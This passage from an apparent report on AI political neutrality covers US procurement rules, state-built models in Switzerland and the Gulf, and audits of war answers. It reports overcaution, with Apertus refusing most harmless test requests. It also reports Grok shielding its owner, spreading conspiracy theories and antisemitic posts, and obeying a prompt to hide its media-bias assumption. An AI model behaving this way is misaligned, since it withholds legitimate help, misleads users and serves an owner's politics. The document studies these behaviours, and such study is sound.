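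EFF accepts that the government may buy services that reflect its views, but argues that it may not use its buying power to influence which services the public can get. In EFF's view, lucrative contracts push companies to add features or biases they would otherwise avoid, and these often reach ordinary users. The Brennan Center's *How Trump’s AI Policy Could Compromise the Technology* (2025) likewise argues that, in practice, companies would have to conform to the administration's ideology.

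The two sides agree on much of the law and differ mainly over whether companies will keep government and public versions apart. Tillipman cites Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act as a precedent for a single version. It required agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and vendors found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain a separate line for the government. A system prompt is much cheaper to duplicate than a product line, which favours Rozenshtein's view. His argument is weaker for post-training, because a second version of a model needs its own training and testing. In the summer of 2025, the contract terms did not yet exist, and neither Rozenshtein nor EFF had any measurements to use.

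Companies may also adapt without being told to. Tillipman describes how a contract dispute with Anthropic led the government to label the company a supply chain risk and order agencies to stop using its technology. By June 2026 a court had temporarily blocked both measures, but the other developers had seen what could happen to a company that defied the government. The dispute was partly over the government's demand to use the models for any lawful purpose, so the case is better evidence of the government's leverage than of pressure on the models' political answers.

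Direct payments explain little of this leverage, and the prospect of later business probably matters more. Hickok reports that xAI agreed in September 2025 to supply Grok for 18 months at $0.42 per agency, and that OpenAI charged $1. Contracts at these prices don't make a company dependent on state money, so Captured Private would be the wrong label.

If agencies enforce the order's neutrality rules only against left-leaning answers, companies will learn to avoid only those. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a Senate subcommittee that the consequences of selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". A group of civil society organisations, including Hickok's, warned OMB that federal use of Grok violates the order, citing its conspiracy theories about South Africa and its statements questioning the Holocaust death toll. In March 2026 Grok was still available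 on a Pentagon platform with more than three million users.

### Changes to Grok's instructions

Grok answers users in its own app and in public replies on X, Musk's social network. Musk has been open about wanting to change its politics. He promised a version that would "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge" and asked users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true". xAI acknowledged several changes to Grok's instructions in 2025:

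- **February.** Grok blocked results saying that Musk and Trump "spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed this to an employee who had changed the prompt without approval.
- **May.** Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated replies, including one about a video of a cat drinking water. According to *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*, the company said that someone had altered the system prompt in violation of its policies. It then began to publish its prompts.
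- **Early July.** New instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, describes the complaints that followed. The prompt also told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.
- **7–8 July.** Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI blamed a code update, live for 16 hours, that had brought back outdated instructions. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* adds that these led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones.
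- **15 July.** xAI admitted that its new model, Grok 4, sometimes searched for the views of Musk or the company when a user asked what it thought. It added a line saying that answers must come from "independent analysis", as Willison (2025) noted.

xAI disowned the February and May changes. The instruction about media bias was evidently deliberate, because xAI kept it when it revised the prompt in mid-July. BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4's problematic responses* quotes the new version, which no longer invites politically incorrect claims. It does tell Grok, "Assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and adds that there is no need to repeat this to the user. Under the executive order, this might still pass as neutral because xAI publishes its prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Few people who read Grok's replies on X are likely to look there.

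The searches for Musk's opinions had a different cause. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that nobody had told Grok 4 to follow its owner. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and searched for what xAI or Musk had said. An owner's views can therefore enter a model's answers through retrieval, without any instruction, if training has linked the model closely enough to the owner.

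Published prompts do not show whether or how training has slanted a model. Hickok writes that xAI acknowledged political bias in its summary document for Grok 4 but did not explain in any detail how it reduced that bias, and that the later document for Grok 4.1 does not contain the word "bias".

The overall shift in Grok's answers is harder to measure. Ball and Hackemann write that Grok's tone shifted quickly after Musk promised to "fix" answers he disliked on birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders, but they give no figures. The incidents show that changes to the instructions had large effects. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told PolitiFact that a single sentence can fundamentally change how such systems respond. But the incidents are a poor measure of Grok's usual answers, since people share the most extreme ones. Measuring the shift requires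 asking the same political questions many times before and after each change. Waight and colleagues included Grok 4 and 4.3 in their 2026 replication, but measured favourable answers about countries, not positions in American party politics.

### Grok and the politics of newspaper owners

Grok resembles an instrumentalised newspaper, one whose owner uses it to intervene in politics. The February instruction is the closest match, because it protected the owner and a political ally from criticism. Grok also fits Hallin's argument that crowded markets produce partisan outlets.

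Grok is less like a newspaper in how its owner's wishes reach the public. Reporters can resist a newspaper's owner, but one person with access to Grok's system prompt can change its answers to everyone within minutes. xAI says an employee did this in February without the company's approval, which suggests that the prompt was less protected at the time than a newspaper's front page.

An assistant's owner also has less control over its exact words than a newspaper owner, who can read an editorial before it goes to print. xAI wrote general instructions for Grok and found out what they produced when users did. Renée DiResta, who studies online manipulation, says that Grok had been quite good at checking facts before the July changes, which was one reason Musk became angry with it. Grok's training evidently led it to give answers that its owner did not want, and crude instructions to change them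 led it to praise Hitler, which embarrassed the company.

### Other developers' definitions of neutrality

The largest American developers define political neutrality differently. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on research into how language models discuss politics, summarises their positions:

| Developer | Stated aim or reported practice | Nearest counterpart in the press |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Political even-handedness", which it checks with an automated test that it has made public | Internal pluralism, with fair treatment of rival camps |
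| OpenAI | No political bias "in any direction", mainly through objectivity | The neutral reporting that most American newspapers claim |
| Google | More reluctance than other models to answer questions about politicians and elections | An editor who leaves a divisive subject out of the paper |

Even-handedness and objectivity can require different answers. If a user asks whether an election was stolen and the evidence shows that it was not, an objective answer would say so, while a strictly even-handed one might give both camps equal space. A common test for bias, which OMB also gives as an example, uses paired prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for one essay in favour of a tax cut and another against it, then compare the essays' length and care and how readily the model argues each side. This works well for disputes about values but less well for factual ones, where equal treatment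 may be a fault.

Outside research suggests that the executive order's two principles can conflict in practice. The primer cites a study in which training models to be more truthful gave them a left-leaning bias. Either the evidence on the tested questions favoured left-leaning positions or the examples of truthful answers were slanted, and these two explanations call for opposite remedies. In both cases, a developer could have trouble satisfying both principles at once.

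Research has found that companies have made unannounced changes to how their models handle politically sensitive topics. A transparency index shows that developers disclose less than they used to. Companies' statements about neutrality are therefore better evidence of what they intend than of how their models answer.

### Written policies and professional norms

Written AI policies partly serve the same purpose as newsroom norms. They publicly commit a company to a standard, and a published test like Anthropic's lets outsiders run the same questions on Claude and competing models. But each developer writes its own policy, chooses its own definition of neutrality and can revise both at any time.

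xAI's experience shows how little a policy does if the company fails to enforce it. The company said the May change violated its "internal policies and core values", so it had a policy, and someone changed the prompt anyway. Its remedy was to let outsiders read the prompts. Employees could still do what reporters do and refuse an order or warn the public, but this depends on the people in the company and whether it protects them.

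The GSA clause adds an outside check by requiring vendors to tell the government within seven days of any change that materially increases bias or makes answers less truthful. Newspapers have no such duty, and few journalists would want to report editorial changes to a government. The clause does not require vendors to notify users of the public versions.

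## Publicly funded models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

In Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, public bodies build language models themselves or own the company that does, whereas the United States government buys its models from private companies. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released Apertus in September 2025 and updated it in July 2026. In Abu Dhabi, the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) makes the Falcon models. Saudi Arabia has ALLaM, the Arabic model behind the HUMAIN Chat app.

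Public ownership of a model doesn't show whether officials control its answers. State Media Monitor assesses ownership and editorial control separately, but it rates only news organisations. The scores below extend its method to language models and are not its own ratings.

### Owners, budgets and boards

Public money paid for most of Apertus. EPFL, the federal university in Lausanne, announced the launch in *Apertus*, which lists more than 10 million hours of processor time from CSCS, funding from the ETH Board, and contributions from partners, mainly the telecoms company Swisscom. EPFL gives no total but says the partners' contributions complemented the public funding.

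The ETH Board oversees two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and four research institutes. Under the Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Federal Institutes of Technology* (1991), the Federal Council (the Swiss government) elects nine of the board's eleven members and can dismiss them for good cause. The presidents of the two universities hold the other seats. The act also makes both universities autonomous and guarantees their freedom of research, although the board can give them orders in justified cases. The two members appointed in June 2025 had made their careers in the food and pharmaceutical industries, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council appoints two new members to ETH Board* (2025). Those look like managerial appointments, but two are too few to show a pattern.

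TII is the research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council (ATRC). Inc. Arabia's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Arabic Version Of Its Falcon LLM* quotes Faisal Al Bannai, a senior ATRC official who also advises the UAE's president. His two roles link Falcon closely to the head of state, but they don't show who appoints ATRC's board or how large TII's budget is. The Abu Dhabi government is also a customer. DGE's *ATRC x TAMM*, a government department's announcement, describes the adoption of Falcon for TAMM, the emirate's public services platform.

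ALLaM began at the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency. Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to launch a powerful new Arabic AI model suite* reports that the company HUMAIN took over the model and trained the current 34-billion-parameter version from scratch. The Public Investment Fund, the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, owns all of HUMAIN, according to Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia launches Humain Chat, its most advanced Arabic AI*. As sole owner, the fund would normally be able to choose the company's managers. Digital Watch's *Humain Chat has been unveiled by Saudi Arabia to drive AI innovation* reports that the crown prince backs the company.

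### The Swiss AI Charter

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes how the model's developers handle contested moral and political questions. They wrote a Swiss AI Charter of eleven articles, drawing on constitutional values such as neutrality, federalism, consensus-building and respect for cultural diversity.

Most of the charter would suit any careful assistant. Apertus should refuse harmful requests, separate facts from opinions and say that it is an AI. But some clauses reflect a particular political tradition. Apertus should prefer local and decentralised solutions, favour consensus over winner-take-all outcomes, and encourage gradual rather than abrupt change. A French centralist, or a dissident who wants immediate regime change, could fairly call this a Swiss bias. The charter does not require the model to support the Swiss government.

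The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents to find out whether the public agreed with the principles. Excluding neutral answers, an average of 97.3% of responses said that chatbots should follow them. This is weaker support than it sounds, because few people would object to accuracy or courtesy, and the team recruited its sample through an online panel and a university laboratory. Respondents ranked verified facts and sound reasoning as far more important than everything else. They ranked the article on collective decision-making, which contains the most distinctively Swiss clauses, among the less important ones.

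The team then used the charter in post-training. For each contested question, they collected answers from several language models, some answering as invented people and some in a role based on the charter. A judge model, given the whole charter, scored each answer from 1 to 9 and compared the top five in pairs. Training then made Apertus more likely to produce answers like the high-scoring ones.

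The judge that helped select the answers that best expressed Swiss values was Qwen3-32B from Alibaba, a company that works under China's rules on political content. To check the judge, the team had Qwen make a good answer progressively worse and tested whether the marks fell. This shows that Qwen gives worse answers lower marks, but not that it marks answers about Taiwan or Xinjiang fairly. In an informal check, nearly all of another Qwen3 model's answers on subjects sensitive in China favoured the Chinese government. Marking answers against a written charter is a different task from writing answers, so the slant may not have affected the marking.

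*Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a final training stage that again used a Qwen model as the judge. A newer Qwen model reviewed the smaller Apertus model's responses to 8,354 prompts and suggested how to follow the charter more closely. The team also tried having Apertus critique its own responses. The resulting model followed the charter better, with a win rate of 73.2% against 67.4% with Qwen, but scored roughly 3% lower on mathematics, so the team chose Qwen. They released the larger model without this stage.

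Apertus also became much more likely to refuse requests over the later stages of training. On a test of mostly harmless requests, the smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% to 81.5%, and the larger model's from 2.9% to 67.6%. Xu and colleagues note that some of the test's requests deserve a refusal, so they report the trend and make no claim about the absolute rate. Most of the increase came from general preference training, before the charter stage. Outsiders can check this for Apertus, though not for Yandex's Alice, because the team released a copy of the model from each stage.

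### What each developer publishes

The Apertus team releases the model's parameters, training data, code and charter. The 2026 release includes the scored answers, so a researcher could test whether the Qwen judge favoured Beijing. Swiss AI's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, states that the developers provide no output filter. The recommended system prompt is also public and includes instructions to respect Swiss constitutional values and to write German the Swiss way, without ß.

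To respect copyright, the team left out websites that block AI crawlers. It also applied the blocks in force in January 2025 to earlier crawls, which removed those sites' older pages. Independent publishers block crawlers more often than state outlets do, so this probably raised the share of state-controlled news in the remaining data.

TII also makes Falcon models available for download. Aletihad's *Technology Innovation Institute announces release of Falcon H1R 7B AI model* (2026) describes Falcon H1R 7B, a reasoning model, as openly available. TII announced Falcon-H1 Arabic, its latest model for Arabic, on the same day in January 2026, according to MEA Tech Watch's *Abu Dhabi’s TII Launches Falcon-H1 Arabic* (2026). In May, TII (2026) announced a small model for analysing images. Anyone who downloads a Falcon model can question it without going through TII's servers, but they can't tell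 from its parameters who chose its training text or who decided which requests it should refuse.

ALLaM 34B is the most closed of the three. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* calls HUMAIN Chat a closed web service and tests the model through the app. HUMAIN (2025) says in its launch statement that more than 600 subject experts and 250 evaluators helped refine the model, and claims "deep alignment with Islamic, Middle Eastern, and cultural nuance". The statement does not name the experts or include their instructions, so they could be scholars correcting errors about Islamic law or officials with a list of forbidden subjects. The app also searches the web in real time, so the choice of sources could affect its answers even if the model itself has no slant.

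### Scores on the three criteria

| Model | State funding predominates | State owns or appoints | State controls answers | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | yes | yes | no | Independent State Funded and Managed |
| Falcon | probably | yes | not established | depends on editorial control |
| ALLaM and HUMAIN Chat | probably | yes | not established | depends on editorial control |

Apertus almost certainly passes the 50% public funding threshold, since its computing time and core funding came from public institutions. TII belongs to a government council and HUMAIN to a sovereign wealth fund, but applying the threshold requires budget figures, which are missing for both. HUMAIN may also earn money from customers, and its owner's investment is not quite the same as a subsidy.

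**Ownership and appointments.** All three meet this criterion through ownership alone. The Swiss universities are federal institutions under federal control, and the Federal Council elects nine of the board's eleven members. Their legal autonomy is still an argument for answering "no" here and placing Apertus one level higher, at Independent State Funded.

Apertus scores "no" on editorial control because researchers chose the data and wrote the charter, the law protects their freedom of research, and outsiders can inspect the results. But this protection is limited, because State Media Monitor looks for binding editorial statutes and independent oversight, such as an ombudsman or complaints procedure, while the Apertus team wrote its own charter and can revise it. The team plans to open the charter to wider public participation.

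Direct evidence of official influence on Falcon and ALLaM is missing. State Media Monitor finds full state control of media in many Middle Eastern countries, which makes such influence plausible but does not show that either model was influenced.

Two of the largest audits of political answers omit these three countries' models: the study of 2,371 political figures by Noels and colleagues, which tested models from five other countries, and the 2026 replication by Waight and colleagues. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* reports high scores for dialects, switching between languages, reasoning and safety, but a model could do well on all of these and still avoid questions about the Saudi royal family, executions or the war in Yemen. The Apertus developers test knowledge of Switzerland, bias and toxicity, but their list of benchmarks has no test of how the model judges the Swiss government or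 foreign conflicts. The "no" for Apertus on editorial control is therefore based on who made the decisions, and the model's answers on those subjects could still be slanted.

On this evidence, Apertus resembles public-service media, which are publicly funded but editorially independent. That independence matters to users such as Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, which uses Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for contradictions between what politicians said and what they later did (CSCS, 2026). The journalists run the model on their own system, so no public body needs to see what they are looking for. If they used a state-controlled model, they would have to consider whether it had omitted the most important contradictions.

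### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

A government can also ask a foreign company to adapt a commercial assistant. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported in February that OpenAI was working with the Emirati company G42 on a version of ChatGPT for the UAE's government. It would be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's. G42's chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother and national security adviser.

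OpenAI officials confirmed that the version was for government use. The claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person and describes what the customer wanted, and the details were still under discussion. Albergotti also reports what OpenAI planned to leave alone:

- **The underlying model.** OpenAI would not retrain it from the beginning, which would cost too much, and would adapt it through post-training.
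- **The public version.** People in the UAE would keep the global ChatGPT, with restrictions only where Emirati law prohibits content.
- **Notice to users.** When a legal restriction affected an answer in the public version, ChatGPT would tell the user.

The notice is an important safeguard because users who learn that the law blocked an answer can look elsewhere. As reported, the plan applies the notice to the public version and leaves open whether officials using the government version would know that its political outlook had been adjusted. Those officials might put the assistant's wording into briefings, letters and school materials, whose readers would see no notice.

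The project is also hard to place in a typology that classifies whole organisations. The UAE does not control OpenAI, although an Emirati investment company backed by G42 bought shares in it. If the reported plan went ahead, OpenAI would sell one product whose political line a government had specified and another that differed from the worldwide version only where the law required, so each product would need its own score. The public version matters more for most residents, since OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* promised to make ChatGPT available nationwide.

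### The case for national models

One of the three main arguments supporters make for national models is that commercial developers neglect many languages. EPFL says 40% of Apertus's training data is not in English and that other models underrepresent languages such as Swiss German and Romansh. HUMAIN makes the same case for more than 400 million Arabic speakers. A company may never recover its investment in a language with few speakers, so public funding makes the most sense for languages like Romansh. Arabic has a large market, so the argument for funding it depends more on dialects and culture.

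Supporters also want independence from foreign suppliers. Xu and colleagues present openly built public models as the alternative to depending on a few providers. In EPFL's announcement, Joshua Tan, who leads a project that offers Apertus to users abroad, compares public AI to highways, water and electricity. Apertus still depends partly on foreign suppliers. *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), notes that Apertus needed more than 4,000 Nvidia chips and that Switzerland was lucky to buy them before the United States restricted exports. Apertus also relied on Alibaba's models to judge its answers.

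One argument for domestic models is that a domestic developer can follow local law more reliably. Apertus's developers designed it to meet Swiss and European rules on data and copyright. HUMAIN's Al-Onaizan says in Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* that full compliance with the Saudi data protection law helps to build trust. But a company that follows local law must follow the laws on speech as well as those on privacy, so citizens gain less from a compliant assistant the more their government restricts criticism.

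Critics worry that such models will become official voices. State Media Monitor argues that media outlets become less independent as the state's share of their budget grows, and that captured outlets can end up fully state-controlled. Ball and Hackemann judged Chinese rules by whether a restriction serves a few powerful people at the expense of users. Cultural adaptation passes that test when it improves a model's handling of a dialect or a religious custom, and fails when it protects a ruling family from criticism. HUMAIN's references to "values" could cover both. The New Arab's *Halal GPT* offers a partial defence by comparing HUMAIN Chat with ChatGPT, which OpenAI has said it aligned with Western values. The comparison shows that national or regional values are common in AI models, but it doesn't establish who may change them.

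Albergotti thinks governments will find AI models harder to control than social media, because people can run open models on their own phones and dissidents can distribute altered versions. This argument applies more to Apertus and Falcon than to ALLaM 34B, which is available only through HUMAIN's service. The argument also depends on people looking for an alternative and being able to install it.

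A national model has little influence if few people choose it. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that Apertus has been downloaded more than four million times, but that weaknesses on key tasks still limit its ability to compete. Governments can avoid this problem by building their models into public services. A resident of Abu Dhabi who dislikes Falcon can use another assistant for homework or recipes, but not for dealing with the government through TAMM.

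## The same war put to different assistants and in different languages

Ownership and law show who could influence an assistant's answers, but not whether the answers differ. *How Biased Are Chatbots on Ukraine War?* (2026) reports a small test of this by Russia Matters, a Harvard project on US–Russian relations. On 21 July 2026, its staff asked five assistants nine questions about the war in Ukraine. Four of the questions illustrate the results well.

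| Assistant | When did the war begin? | Who started it? | Who is responsible for its continuation? | Who is winning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (United States) | 2022, though some analysts say 2014 | Russia, under Putin | Mainly Russia; some analysts also cite Ukraine's refusal to cede land and Western aid | Neither; a stalemate with marginal Russian gains |
| Mistral (France) | 2022, after conflict in Donbas from 2014 | Putin (Russia) | Russia "for escalating", Ukraine "for resisting", and Western nations through military aid | Neither; a stalemate |
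| DeepSeek (China) | 2022, with roots in 2014 | Russia | Russia and Ukraine, and indirectly arms suppliers | Neither; Russia is advancing slowly |
| Alice (Russia) | 2022, after fighting in Donbas in 2014 | Declined, then "Russia" | Declined | Neither; a stalemate |
| Lapathoniia (Ukraine) | 2014, with a full-scale phase from 2022 | Russia | Russia | Russia has an advantage |

### Answers that follow, avoid or contradict the home government

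Lapathoniia's starting date matches Ukraine's official position that Russia began the war in 2014, when it seized Crimea and backed separatists in the eastern region of Donbas. The other four assistants chose 2022 but also mentioned 2014, so the disagreement is mostly about which events count as part of the war.

Alice mainly avoided the subject and did not repeat the Kremlin's claim that Ukraine and the West are to blame for the war. When asked who started the war, who was responsible for starting it and who was responsible for continuing it, Alice gave its fixed reply about topics on which it might be mistaken. The first time, it gave this reply in Russian to a question in English. When the testers added "In English", Alice answered "Russia".

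On another question, Alice contradicted the Russian government. When asked whether the conflict was a war or a "special military operation", the Kremlin's term, it called the conflict a war and added that international legal analysis had characterised Russia's use of force as an act of aggression. Whatever caused the refusals evidently did not apply to this question, at least in English.

DeepSeek blamed Russia for starting the war, but when asked which countries benefit, it named the United States first, then Turkey and North Korea. It left out China, which supplies drone parts to both sides, and Russia Matters sees this as the Chinese Communist Party's line. None of the five assistants named its own country. Claude listed China, India and arms manufacturers in general, while Alice listed the United States, the EU, China and Ukraine. The omission means little for Ukraine, which has lost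 so much in the war, but it means more for the United States, China and Russia, because at least one foreign assistant named each of them.

Lapathoniia contradicted its government on who is winning. Ukrainian and Western commentators were then claiming that the war had turned in Ukraine's favour, but Lapathoniia said Russia had the advantage and cited Ukraine's staffing problems and limited access to Starlink terminals. Russia Matters finds this remarkable for an assistant from a country at war. But the answer may have been an accident of what Lapathoniia's web search returned, and not the result of anyone making it independent of the government. When asked who benefits, Lapathoniia summarised an article from Quora, a question-and-answer site, and dismissed most of its other material as irrelevant. It also described the front as a stalemate three questions after saying Russia had the advantage.

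The testers asked each question once, in English, through free accounts. Alice went from refusing to answer to answering "Russia", which suggests that another run might have produced different results. The choice of English also matters a great deal for Alice, which mostly endorsed Kremlin narratives when Policy Genome questioned it in Russian. The comparison is useful mainly because Russia Matters printed the answers, so readers can correct its summary. The summary says that DeepSeek dated the war to 2024 and that Mistral blamed only Russia for the war's continuation, but the printed answers contradict both claims.

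### The same models in 112 languages

Comparing assistants from different countries mixes the effects of the company, the law and the training text. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, published in September 2026, used the same models throughout and changed only the language. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each rated how strongly they agreed with each of 20 statements about the war, ten times in each of 112 languages, for a total of 67,200 ratings.

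The statements form ten pairs. In one pair, the pro-Russian statement says that Russia's historical ties to Crimea provide a legitimate basis for its claim to the peninsula, and the pro-Ukrainian statement says the same of Ukraine's internationally recognised borders. The study then calculates a balance for each language:

balance = average agreement with the pro-Russian statements − average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian statements

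The balance can range from −100 to 100. If a model's average agreement were 20 with the Russian side and 70 with the Ukrainian side, its balance would be −50.

| Language | Balance |
|---|---|
| Ukrainian | −70.5 |
| Swedish | −53.9 |
| Russian | −45.0 |
| Mandarin Chinese | −42.7 |
| Sango (Central African Republic) | −27.3 |

The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, including Russian. This is further evidence that Russian web text alone does not explain why Alice endorses Kremlin narratives. But a Ukrainian speaker and a Russian speaker using the same model would get noticeably different assessments, 25.5 points apart on this scale.

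The study also averaged the results for each country's languages and compared these averages with the country's politics. Countries whose languages produced a weaker lean toward Ukraine tended to give Ukraine less aid relative to the size of their economies (a correlation of −0.71 across 41 donors), have more favourable public opinion of Russia (0.57 across 35 countries) and give Ukraine less support in UN votes (0.38 across 183). Removing any one pair of statements barely changed these figures, and all three models showed the same general pattern.

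The study proposes that the correlations arise from information warfare that reaches models through their training text. But ordinary journalism could produce the same correlations. Polish newspapers reflect a society hostile to the invasion, and that hostility also helps explain Polish aid. The study did not examine training text, though it acknowledges that doing so would be necessary to trace particular narratives.

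Weak language skills may also explain some of the variation, because a model that understands little Sango might rate everything near the middle of the scale and so seem more sympathetic to Russia. Poor comprehension is unlikely to explain the result in Mandarin.

Research on other wars has used death tolls, which are easier to compare than opinions because two different figures for the same attack can't both be right. In a 2025 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*, Christoph Steinert and Daniel Kazenwadel studied how the user's language affects ChatGPT's estimates of conflict fatalities. *Geopolitical Divisions* cites their work as a comparison of questions in Arabic and Hebrew, and in Turkish and Kurdish. These are the languages of opposing sides, whose media often report different numbers of dead.

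### Sixty models and fourteen Russian narratives

The Institute of the Estonian Language, which the Estonian government funds, has tested whether models resist Russian propaganda. It asked 60 models 75 questions in English, Russian and Estonian. The questions covered 14 narratives, such as the claim that Russia was legitimately evacuating Ukrainian children from war zones. *New report raises concerns over Russian propaganda spread by Europe’s flagship AI* (Desmarais, 2026) describes the scoring scale, which runs from 1 for an answer that amplifies false or misleading claims to 5 for a balanced one.

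Each narrative appeared in neutral, biased and manipulative wordings, according to The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?*. A model that answers a neutral question correctly can still lose marks by accepting the premise of a loaded one. This may be why Mistral did badly here, although its answer to Russia Matters stated without hedging that Putin had started the war. All four Mistral models scored below 40%, and the most advanced of them ranked 47th. Claude Fable 5 came first with 95.2, and models from Nvidia and Alibaba were also near the top.

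Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, including those from other Claude models and their competitors. Disinformation experts from Propastop, an Estonian group that monitors propaganda, validated the judge, so gross errors are unlikely, but a small preference for answers written in Claude's style could still have affected the order at the top. Such a preference explains Mistral's position less convincingly. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in April 2026 that Mistral's assistant Le Chat repeated false claims 50% of the time in English and 56.6% in French.

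The cause of Mistral's weakness is harder to establish. NewsGuard suspects the Pravda network, a group of websites that publishes Russian propaganda in bulk, apparently to reach search engines and assistants. But the models had no web search during the Estonian test, so the network could have affected those results only through the training data. At least 12 of Mistral's answers referred to outlets such as RT and Sputnik, so the models seem to have learned to name these outlets as sources.

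Mistral objected that the institute had tested "raw" models, before customers had adapted and checked them, and said that its workplace product filters out questionable sources. Trabucchi, in *European AI and the propaganda test*, accepts that this is technically reasonable but notes that many users and public bodies do not use the models through that product. Arvi Tavast, the institute's director, concluded that commercial models seem more robust than open ones. Nvidia's Nemotron 3, which anyone can download, is an exception because it scored well. The institute publishes its scores and methods through its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, so other researchers can check how far the ranking depends on particular questions.

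### Two accounts of Crimea

Large tests reduce each answer to a number, so they reveal little about the content of competing accounts. Li and colleagues compared the accounts themselves. They took articles from state-controlled outlets in Russia and Ukraine, extracted individual factual statements, and grouped them by topic.

Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined Russia". Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia "annexed" it. The same events look different throughout the coverage:

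| Subject | Russian state-controlled media | Ukrainian state-controlled media |
|---|---|---|
| The 2014 referendum | A vote of 96–97% for "reunification" | An "illegitimate annexation" under military pressure |
| The Kerch Strait Bridge | Construction milestones and technical specifications | A link to "illegally-annexed" territory |
| Sergey Aksyonov, Crimea's Russian-backed leader | His official title and policies | The head of a "puppet government" |
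| The Mejlis, a Crimean Tatar assembly | Allegations of extremism and a legal ban | Legitimate representatives living under occupation |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 made this comparison from statements without country labels, although the wording would often reveal the country. A separate method supports the main result. The researchers had a program work out which country each article came from by choosing from 19 yes-or-no questions. For 93.9% of the sampled articles, it used the question of whether the text described Crimea as part of Russia.

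Many of the statements in the Russian coverage are accurate on their own. The bridge is as long as reported, and Russian officials did announce that referendum result. The slant comes from the choice of details and from verbs that presuppose an answer to the legal question. A fact-checker who examined each sentence separately could miss much of it.

The Russian account is far more common in English. The comparison covered 215,984 English-language articles from Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones, so Russian outlets supplied 95–99% of the statements on most Crimean topics. In the countries' own languages, the totals were nearly equal, but Russian outlets supplied 96% of the statements about the bridge and Ukrainian outlets supplied 68% of those about the Mejlis.

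A model's training data from the English web still includes far more than these two groups of outlets, and most Western newspapers write "annexed". That may help explain why American models lean toward Ukraine despite the imbalance in state media. Retrieval can be more vulnerable to this imbalance, because an assistant may base an answer on only a few articles.

The five answers about when the war began also show why a single omission proves little about a model's national alignment. Alice mentioned the 2014 fighting in Donbas but not the seizure of Crimea, an omission that would suit the Russian government, which regards Crimea as Russian. But Mistral, a French model, also left out Crimea, and France does not recognise Russia's claim to it.

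### Questions of fact, law and judgement

What counts as a neutral answer about a war depends on the question. Evidence can settle whether Russian soldiers killed civilians in Bucha. They did, so a neutral assistant has to say so and cannot give the Kremlin's denial equal weight.

Vague answers to factual questions are harder to score than false ones. The Geopost, a news site, describes an Estonian report in which DeepSeek vaguely acknowledged international concern about Bucha and added that "China has consistently supported peace and dialogue". A scorer looking only for false statements might pass this answer, although it does not tell the user what happened.

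Because a model can be equally wrong in every language, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* scores accuracy and language differences separately. In September 2026, it asked Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus why a court had annulled the first round of Romania's 2024 presidential election. In two of three rounds of testing, the model confirmed the annulment in Russian but denied it in English and Romanian. The disagreement revealed an error, but only the court's decision could show which answer was correct, and a researcher who relied on the English answer would have reached the wrong conclusion.

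Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, but the UN General Assembly has affirmed that it belongs to Ukraine. A neutral answer about its status would distinguish control from legal title, give the prevailing legal view and report that Russia disputes it. Some tests don't allow such an answer. Li and colleagues, for example, asked models 720 questions about disputed territories and required them to choose one claimant. They compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia and separately measured whether answers were consistent across languages. When models consulted state media from all the claimants, their answers became more consistent but agreed less with Wikipedia.

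Answers about Taiwan are even harder to score, because governments disagree about its status and some use deliberately ambiguous wording. Most models take different positions on its sovereignty in Chinese and English, but this difference does not show which language produced the better answer. A scorer who uses one government's wording as the standard is taking a side in the dispute.

Who benefits from a war is largely a matter of judgement. The list of countries changes depending on whether one counts arms sales, cheap oil, captured land or diplomatic influence. A neutral answer would state the criterion used and apply it to every country, including the assistant's own. None of the five assistants asked in July did this fully.

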